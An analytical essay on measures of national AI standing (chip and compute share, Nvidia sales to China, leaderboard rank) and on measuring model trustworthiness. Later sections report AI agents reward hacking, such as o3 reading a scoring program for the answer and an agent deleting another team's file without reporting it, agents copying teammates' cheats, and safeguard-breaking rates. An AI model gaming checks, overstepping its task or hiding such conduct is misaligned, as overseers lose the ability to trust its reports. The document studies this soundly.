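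Chips are also much harder to copy than models. A Chinese lab can collect millions of Claude's answers in a month, but Huawei can't get the memory its chips need that way. Its output depends on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor, which requires specialized factories to make, and export controls limit how much Huawei can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are so much faster that Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's when measured in H100-equivalents.

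Finally, a chip shortage limits a country whatever it wants to do with AI. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research (including training), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). CNAS (2026) calls chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing. Capri (2026), in *The AI race isn’t about models, it’s about infrastructure*, argues that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls data centres, cloud services and undersea cables as well as chips.

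A single number for compute doesn't distinguish training from inference. How fast a model generates an answer often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but reads from memory only twice as fast. The Huawei chip may cost about half as much, so the two could be about equal in memory speed per dollar. Based on these specifications, China's share of the capacity to generate tokens may be larger than its share of the capacity to do calculations.

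### Building fast and buying early

A compute target would reward speed above all. The world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a data centre that opens two months late adds 15 percent less to its country's share on opening day than it would have added on time, and one that opens six months late adds 38 percent less. Officials with a share target would have good reason to shorten reviews of a site's noise, water use and air pollution, or to let a developer run its own gas turbines while it waits for a grid connection.

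China is already building computing capacity quickly. Its plan to 2030 calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure and includes clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, is developing gigawatt-scale parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This may be sensible, given how short of computing capacity China is. A target would add pressure to build even where there was no obvious use for the chips.

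It would also encourage hoarding chips. Epoch mostly counts a chip when the supplier delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers, and the chip may not be used until weeks or months later. A government could raise its share by buying chips before the data centres were ready, and those chips would age while other buyers went without. CNAS already worries that rising chip prices will shut out researchers, and wants Congress to increase funding for the public computing they use. Outside groups that test models for dangerous behaviour also depend on such access.

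The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have regulated compute share directly. It would have required some companies to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The Trump administration rescinded it before it took effect. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that limits on middle-tier countries such as India and Malaysia could push them towards a rival AI stack led by China. The rule might therefore have reduced the American share of tokens while protecting the American share of compute by location.

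### Efficiency, use and security

Compute share doesn't measure improvements in methods, which can replace hardware. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful preparation of its training data. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If a Chinese lab halves the computing a job needs, China can do twice as many of those jobs while its compute share stays the same.

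The share also doesn't reflect how chips are used, so a chip that ranks videos counts as much as an identical one that tests a model for dangerous abilities. Epoch's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's main AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30 percent of the world total. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind alone could have had anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. But most AI chips were clearly not working for these labs. Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose advertisements and posts.

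Security is probably the most important thing for safety that compute share leaves out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Like a token count, compute share would not reflect the theft, because the data centre would lose no chips.

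One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take 93 days, which gives the owner far more time to notice. But a data centre has to send answers to its customers. If a token is about four bytes of text, a site that writes 250 billion tokens a day sends out a terabyte of answers a day. A stolen model is easier to hide in heavier traffic, so a busier site needs better monitoring and stricter separation between the machines that hold weights and those that face the internet.

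These precautions cost money and time. If they add 5 percent to the cost of a data centre, a company with a fixed budget gets about 5 percent fewer chips. If redesigning the network also delays the opening by two months, the combined loss of share on opening day is nearly 19 percent. A compute target would work against security even more than a token target would, because a delayed data centre adds nothing to the count until it opens, while a lab that delays a model can often keep selling the old one.

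A large lead in compute limits some of the damage from the theft of a model's weights. A rival government that stole them but had few chips could run fewer copies and would struggle to develop the model further. The lead offers little protection against a criminal gang, because the whole model fits on one server with eight recent chips.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Selling American chips to China is a good test of the measures because they lead to different conclusions about it. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Beijing then told its technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia. In December, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200. The chips would pass through the United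 States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve the exports faster, so the low sales were apparently not due to a lack of official effort.

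By August, China had let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that American licences apparently allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Any chips that ByteDance keeps in Malaysia would be designed by an American company and owned by a Chinese one, but located in Malaysia.

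On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after the new American rules on remote access to chips, and a week after Jensen Huang stepped down. Huang had defended the sales for years, and in April called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia withdrew even though Washington had approved the sales.

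Suppose Nvidia has one more million H200s to sell. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, because its advantage over the H100 is in memory. Assume the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 72 percent of them in the United States. Assume also, with invented token figures, that the world processes 900 trillion tokens a day, 800 trillion of them on American chips and 450 trillion with American models, and that the new chips add 100 trillion tokens a day, all from models made in the buyer's country.

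| American share of | Before | Chips go to China | Chips go to an American buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, credited by chip | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Tokens, credited by model | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Compute, credited by location | 72% | 69% | 73% |

If tokens count toward the chip's country, the sale to China raises the American share, but so does a sale at home. The sale to China raises it more only if the chips would otherwise go unsold or if they replace Huawei's. When supply is as tight as CNAS describes, another buyer will usually take the American chips. Under the other two measures, the sale to China lowers the American share.

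The dispute came up at the Axios event in September 2025 where Krishnan called market share the metric. Earlier that afternoon, Amodei had argued that selling chips to China was self-defeating for anyone who wanted market share for the whole American stack, because even older chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical progress, Axios reported. In effect, Amodei credited tokens to the maker of the model and Krishnan to the maker of the chip. Each had a reason to prefer his measure, since Amodei's company competes with Chinese models and Krishnan was defending the administration's policy.

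The evidence since then mostly supports Amodei's view in the short run. Memory supply limits Huawei's production more than money does, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that China's shortage of AI chips will get worse. Huawei can probably sell whatever it makes, so Nvidia's sales would take little revenue from it. According to the same article, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

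The quantity of chips sold matters a great deal. Krishnan told the Politico conference that the United States was selling only older chips and not "in enough quantity" to matter, Broadband Breakfast reported. The later decision to sell H200s weakened his point about the chips' age, but not necessarily his point about quantity. If ByteDance and Tencent had each received 100,000 H200s, the total would have been about a tenth of China's estimated compute at the end of 2025. That would help a Chinese lab considerably without changing which country was ahead.

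Krishnan's argument is stronger over a longer period. Epoch expects Huawei's main constraint to begin shifting from memory to chip performance by 2028, and research money should help more with performance than with memory. Developers who keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software, also do less to improve Huawei's alternative. Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia purchases suggest that Chinese officials took the threat to Huawei seriously. Too few H200s arrived to test either prediction properly.

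None of the three measures covers what Chinese labs would do with the chips. They could train models with weak safeguards, or do more testing and monitoring, which is harder when chips are scarce. The United States could have made sales depend on such precautions, but the reported terms concerned tariffs, quantities and location.

### Inspecting the hardware

The one real advantage of compute for safety is that people can physically inspect it. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, housed in buildings visible in satellite images. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so an inspection agreement for their largest data centres and a few Chinese ones would cover much of it. Inspectors could count chips, check how operators protect model weights, and use power and network records to judge whether a site was training one large model or serving many customers.

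Governments can also connect to data centres remotely. China has a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing power, and CGTN's figures imply that it covered about 73 percent of the country's AI capacity in March 2026. The platform is meant to match customers with spare capacity, and there is no sign that it checks what models do. But it shows that a government can track most of its country's AI hardware.

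Smuggled chips would be the obvious weakness in an agreement. Epoch says a lab with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. The median estimate for smuggling is two thirds of that capacity. Known resellers often deal in hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time, so the hardware is probably scattered among many buyers, and gathering it into one large cluster would be difficult to hide. More efficient training is a harder problem. If researchers learn to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, inspectors will have to watch data centres a tenth of the size, and there are many more of those.

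A high national share helps with inspection mainly because a government has legal power over the chips on its own territory. The United States has 72 percent of recent AI compute, so Congress could require inspections of most of the world's new AI hardware without negotiating with other countries. A share target would give officials no reason to pass such a law and might discourage them, since inspections could slow construction or reveal idle chips.

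## Benchmark rank

Benchmark rank reflects how good a country's best model is, while token and chip counts measure how much AI the country runs. In July 2026 a Chinese model took first place on a leaderboard for building web pages. The next day, a presidential adviser cited the result as a reason not to regulate AI.

### Tests and votes

A fixed test, such as the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, gives every model the same questions and checks the replies against known answers. Researchers can rerun it whenever a new model appears, but once the best models all score close to 100 percent, the test is "saturated" and can't show which of them is better.

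An arena has no answer key. A user types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the user votes for the better response. The best-known site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains. On the usual scale, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

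R is a model's score, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1, which is a gap of 70 points. If B also beats C by 60 to 40, C is 70 points below B, and the formula predicts that A would win 69 percent of votes against C, even if no one has voted on that pair. With dozens of models, software searches for the set of scores that best fits all the votes.

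That prediction can be wrong if voters like A for its looks and C for its accuracy, because a single score represents quality on only one dimension.

### What the number one leaves out

Rank doesn't show how far apart models are. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* for late December 2025, the sixth model led the seventh by 46 points, enough to win 57 percent of votes between them. The seventh led the ninth by only four points, which means votes between those two would split almost evenly.

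Rank also hides uncertainty. The second-placed model on that list had 1,647 votes and a margin of error of 17 points either way, so LMArena put its likely rank between second and fifth. The seventh-placed model could have been thirteenth.

Customers also consider price. In June 2026, Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,654 points and 40 dollars per million tokens, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 1,593 points and 3.65 dollars. By the formula, voters would prefer Fable's web page to GLM's 59 percent of the time, at 11 times the price. Some customers would pay that for a difficult job, but probably not for every routine one.

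### Kimi K3 reaches Washington

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it immediately took first place on Arena's Frontend Code leaderboard. It scored 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead that list, and its predecessor had ranked 18th, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. Fortune (2026) reported that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it "may be the single biggest release of the year". He also told The Information that K3 challenged the belief that Chinese open models advance only by distillation.

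On 17 July, David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the result "concerning". He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* suggests the post was partly aimed at Anthropic. Five weeks earlier, the company had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue.

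Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", though it also mentioned distillation, smuggled chips and the stronger American models on the way. TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”* reported that the investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks and added that immigration policy was scaring off talent. The critic Gary Marcus wanted Congress to investigate, pointing out that American spending on data centres was about eight times China's. The fund manager Gavin Baker thought K3 was bad news for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for companies that sell chips and power.

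Sacks's argument is a weak explanation of the result. K3 led Fable 5 by 48 points, so voters would prefer K3's web pages about 57 percent of the time. The push for pre-approval had only just begun, so it can't explain the quality of models that American labs had already trained. The June order against Anthropic interrupted Fable's sales and may also have affected its score. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 12 July Arena recalculated Fable's coding score from votes cast since 1 July, when the model returned. K3 would still have beaten Fable's June score of 1,654, although scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable.

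His argument works better as a forecast. A 30-day government review would use up a quarter of a four-month American lead, or a sixth of a six-month one. If there were no lead, it would put American companies behind. The effect of a review therefore depends largely on the size of the lead, which first place on one leaderboard can't establish.

### The same model on other tests

In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI was more modest than the headlines, writing that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That description fits the other results: the mathematics figures from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, the office-work scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), and the security results from UK AISI and CAISI.

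| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, by vote (Frontend Code Arena) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA v2) | 1,668 | 1,760 (Fable 5) |
| Hardest mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 39% | Close to 90% |
| Software faults used to run any code (ExploitBench) | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a practice network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

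The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards for the security tests, so the last two rows compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Artificial Analysis put K3 third on its overall index, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3 cost 94 cents per task, roughly half as much as Opus 4.8 but nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and three times as much as GLM-5.2. A few days later, Artificial Analysis found that K3 took 56 minutes on average for long office tasks, 2.5 times as long as Fable 5.

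The firm's test of factual knowledge is harder to summarise. K3 answered 46 percent of questions correctly, up from 33 percent for the earlier Kimi K2.6. But the "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, rose from 39 to 51 percent. Wrong answers as a share of all questions barely changed, from 26 to 28 percent, while K3 declined to answer far less often. Of the answers K3 gave, 37 percent were wrong, compared with 44 percent for K2.6. Whether K3 is more reliable depends on which of these figures a user cares about, and a rank shows none of them.

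The newsletter writer thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. A preliminary result on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also put it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, exactly in line with the existing trend for Chinese models. Ethan Mollick, who studies business uses of AI, complained that people were drawing quick conclusions from "fairly saturated benchmarks" without trying K3 on very hard problems.

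In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. If the estimates are comparable, which is doubtful, the gap shrank by about two months between April and July. That would be a real change, and Sacks could fairly point to it, but most of the lead would remain.

### Twenty-seven tries

Labs can also raise a model's rank without building a better model. The fullest study of this, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), examined two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 companies and labs. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private models on the main arena, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had 27.

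Picking the best of several scores raises the reported score even if every version is identical, because votes are a sample and each score includes some luck. If the luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two identical models will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real arena. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

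Arena replied that the identical models' margins of error overlapped, so their scores did not conflict. That's correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still gains four places. Arena also estimated that choosing among 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in. That estimate seems about right for gains from luck alone. The paper's simulation is less convincing. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but a later passage gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena also objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

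The advantage from real differences between versions doesn't fade. Arena regards this as a benefit, since its votes help companies find their best model. That is true to the extent that voters' taste matches quality. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can instead overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

Companies with many models in the arena also collect more of its users' requests, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena data, while 83 open-weight models shared 30 percent. To test the effect of this data, they trained versions of one model on different mixtures. When arena data made up 70 percent of the mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built to imitate the arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed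 out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain in the real arena could be quite different.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena also had an interest, because its business depends on people trusting the scores.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on Arena. Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters, and it differed from the model that people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the downloadable version to the list, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2025).

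### Leaked questions and cheating

Fixed tests have a different weakness. Their questions often end up on the internet, and from there in the next model's training data. A model that can solve half the problems on a test will score 60 percent if it has memorized the answers to a random fifth of them. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of a popular school mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

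Models can also cheat during a test. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30 percent of runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one case, it searched the scoring program for the already calculated answer and submitted that. Such cheating raises a model's rank if nobody reads the record of the run.

According to thezvi, labs used to train on test questions fairly openly, and better tests have since made that harder. A lab can still raise its rank less openly by concentrating on the short, self-contained problems that benchmarks favour, or by running every test at the highest effort setting, as Moonshot did with K3. Neither method is dishonest, but a customer who uses a cheaper setting will get a weaker model than the one in the ranking.

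### What Arena changed

Arena adopted some of the critics' suggestions. As of April 2026, its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, give a model tested anonymously only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive after its release. A company that announces a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

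Arena did not adopt the two changes that would have done the most to stop companies from choosing which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Companies may still test as many versions as Arena has room for, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Arena also still gives them users' conversations with those models.

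Other corrections show how easily a score can reward the wrong thing. Arena's agent ranking included a "steerability" score for how well a model fixed mistakes that the user pointed out. A model could do very well by making twenty mistakes and fixing them all, but it earned no credit for making none. In September 2026, Arena began to score every turn, so that getting things right the first time counts. It had already adjusted other rankings in May, after finding that voters favoured the answer on the left.

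In October Arena added an index of misconduct by agents, such as unauthorised actions, and in November it divided the agent ranking into six indexes, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. These changes should give buyers a better picture, but they also give officials more rankings in which to look for a first place.

### What a race for first place rewards

First place doesn't last long, so making it a target rewards speed. Google took first place on the main leaderboard on November 14, 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it on the 21st. In the earlier example, a two-week delay reduced a model's tokens by between 3 and 12 percent. The same delay can mean the model never reaches first place. Claude Opus 5 joined the coding leaderboard 11 days after K3, so if Moonshot had spent two more weeks on safety tests, K3 would have faced a newer rival from the start. The British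 and American testers published their results on K3 a week after its release, when the argument in Washington was already well under way.

An arena also rewards what voters can see. They notice an ugly page or a button that doesn't work, but few would notice that the page stores passwords unsafely. A refusal will usually lose the vote, whether or not it was justified. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well with users for similar reasons, and a lab that tests dozens of versions on voters is more likely to find one like it.

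Fixed tests can discourage models from admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, a model with a 20 percent chance of being right gains by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely right than wrong. The knowledge index from Artificial Analysis appears to use this penalty, since its published scores match right answers minus wrong ones. On a test without the penalty, a lab that taught its model to admit ignorance would probably fall in the ranking.

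### Ability and volume

Still, rank is a more direct measure of ability than token share. A lab can't solve more FrontierMath problems by cutting its prices, giving away free use or letting its agents reread their notes. In the week K3 reached first place, the five most used models on OpenRouter all came from other Chinese companies, Axios reported. They were cheap and good enough for routine work, but their popularity is weak evidence of who could build the most capable system. If AI does have a capability threshold, a government should watch ability.

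Hard tests are also still informative. The gap between 39 and 90 percent on FrontierMath is too large to be luck, and it was visible within days of K3's release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, thinks public benchmarks are becoming less useful for judging models. An OpenAI researcher known as roon is more hopeful, because test makers have become more careful and many companies now keep private tests. Both may be right, since labs can train on public tests but not on private ones.

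A government that wants to track AI capability would do better to average results from many hard tests and express the gap in months behind the leader, as CAISI does. Unlike a target of first place, this figure shows the size of the gap and can have a margin of error. A first-place target would reward a lab equally for winning by one point or by a hundred.

A country might also struggle to lead on both rank and tokens. *Leaderbored*, a post by benn, attributes the repeated changes in first place to a shortage of computers. The company with the best model attracts customers and has to use its machines to serve them, while its rivals use theirs to train something better. The post concedes that this explanation leaves out a lot, including talent and data. But if it is even partly right, winning more tokens makes it harder for a lab to stay at the top of the leaderboard.

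## Measuring whether a model can be trusted

A model can lead the world in tokens and top a leaderboard while it invents facts or cheats on its work. A government that cared about this would have to measure trustworthy capability, the ability to do useful work while keeping errors, misconduct and misuse below a stated level, as shown by independent evidence. A good measure of it would have five properties:

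- It defines the harm clearly enough that two people reading the same record would usually agree on whether it happened.
- It has a known denominator, since ten failures in a hundred tries are much worse than ten in a million.
- Somebody other than the developer runs the tests.
- A lab can't easily raise its score without improving its model.
- The score adds information beyond general ability, which labs already have every reason to improve.

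### Safety scores that track ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how well existing safety benchmarks met the last condition. They first combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic, into one capabilities score. To choose the weights, they used principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of tests on which the models differ most. That one number accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed:

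ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places on the two lists. Identical rankings give 1, or 100 percent, and opposite rankings give −1.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that researchers often used to measure alignment, had a 78.7 percent correlation with the capabilities score. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5 percent. This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because the capabilities score combines several tests and so contains less noise than a single test. But a lab could still have raised its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. The researchers call presenting such a gain as safety progress "safetywashing". They treated correlations below 40 percent as low and asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to publish their correlation with capabilities.

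A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients benefit whatever the cause. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would have one too.

The 2024 results came from chatbots, and later evidence on agents is more encouraging. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined how often models broke the rules in cybersecurity tests. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models didn't clearly do so more or less often. AISI thinks training methods matter more than capability. If that's right, a cheating rate provides information that is missing from a capability score.

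### Counting how often agents cheat

The broadest public record of such conduct is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched it in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark covers reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

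Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios, repeats every variant five times and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

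The gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be luck. Small gaps mean much less, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a problem concentrated in one of them. Astra would score 0.8 percent if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The average would then be of little use to a company whose work resembled that scenario.

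Gray Swan keeps its test items private and pays for the public tests itself. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers whose models it tests. Another of its benchmarks measures excessive token generation, which a volume target would encourage.

The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on who does the audit. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security firm Dreadnode, mentions two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests that had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 records audited individually. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successes involved cheating, and excluding them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 percent to 26.1 percent.

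Instructions also affect how often models cheat. A stern warning cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more after a warning. Two labs that audit their own models with different instructions could therefore publish very different cheating rates for equally honest models.

Asking a model about its behavior can't replace an audit. AISI found that models called their own attempted cheating wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI model it used to search the records misses some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes how to avoid relying on unreliable judges by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count reliable, but only for the shortcuts that someone thought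 to plant.

Nearly all these scores come from agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 percent of the time after they saw a cheat that had passed. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that runs agents in teams can't safely assume that they will cheat at the same rate as they do alone.

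### One attempt or fifty

The tracker also measures how well safeguards resist people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4 percent of single attempts on chemical weapons, and Neon's in 5.7 percent. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried fifty times would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95 percent chance against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once will probably fail again. But attackers also learn from their failures, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan found the safeguards weaker under sustained pressure.

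A model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on whether attempts or people are counted. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, participants got past a model's safeguards in 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26 percent) succeeded at least once. A company could truthfully advertise the 2.8 percent figure, but the 26 percent figure is closer to what a government should worry about.

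The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is more informative than whether they can be broken. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 systems, found weaknesses in the safeguards of every one, so all of them would have failed a pass-or-fail test. But experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as they had needed for another released six months earlier, a large improvement that such a test would not show.

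AISI is independent of the companies, repeats most tasks ten times and runs laboratory and human studies that few others could. But the trends report deliberately doesn't compare named models, so a buyer can't use it to choose a supplier. AISI has published some results by name, including the joint test of Kimi K3, but it keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret.

### Admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures a different kind of honesty, whether a model admits when it doesn't know an answer. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), an AI agent generated the test's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources in six fields, including law and health. The model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test's hallucination rate, which rose for Kimi K3, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't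 answer correctly. The overall index is right answers minus wrong ones.

The hallucination rate and the index can rank models quite differently from accuracy alone. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reports 39 percent accuracy and an 81 percent hallucination rate for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 49 percent of all questions, for an index of about −10. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent of questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26 percent, so its index was about −6. By this measure, Haiku was the better model to ask, even though it gave less than half as many correct answers.

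A model that declined every question would have scored zero and beaten both. The hallucination rate is even easier to game this way, because the same model would have a perfect 0 percent, so a buyer also needs the accuracy figure.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. The rate was 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. This is almost the reverse of Gray Swan's ranking, where Astra came first and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs. Averaging the two results into one trust score would be a mistake, because a programmer who leaves an agent alone with a database should care more about cheating, while a pharmacist looking up drug interactions should care more about hallucination.

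### How long a task, and how reliably

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish, timed by how long skilled people need for them. It fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The headline figure is h, but a 50% success rate is a poor basis for trusting a model.

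METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For GPT-5, in August 2025, this was about 25 minutes, while h, the length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8, and extending the curve to 99 percent success gives a task length of roughly half a minute. Today's models can do far longer tasks than GPT-5, but the gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it can nearly always do still matters to anyone who relies on it.

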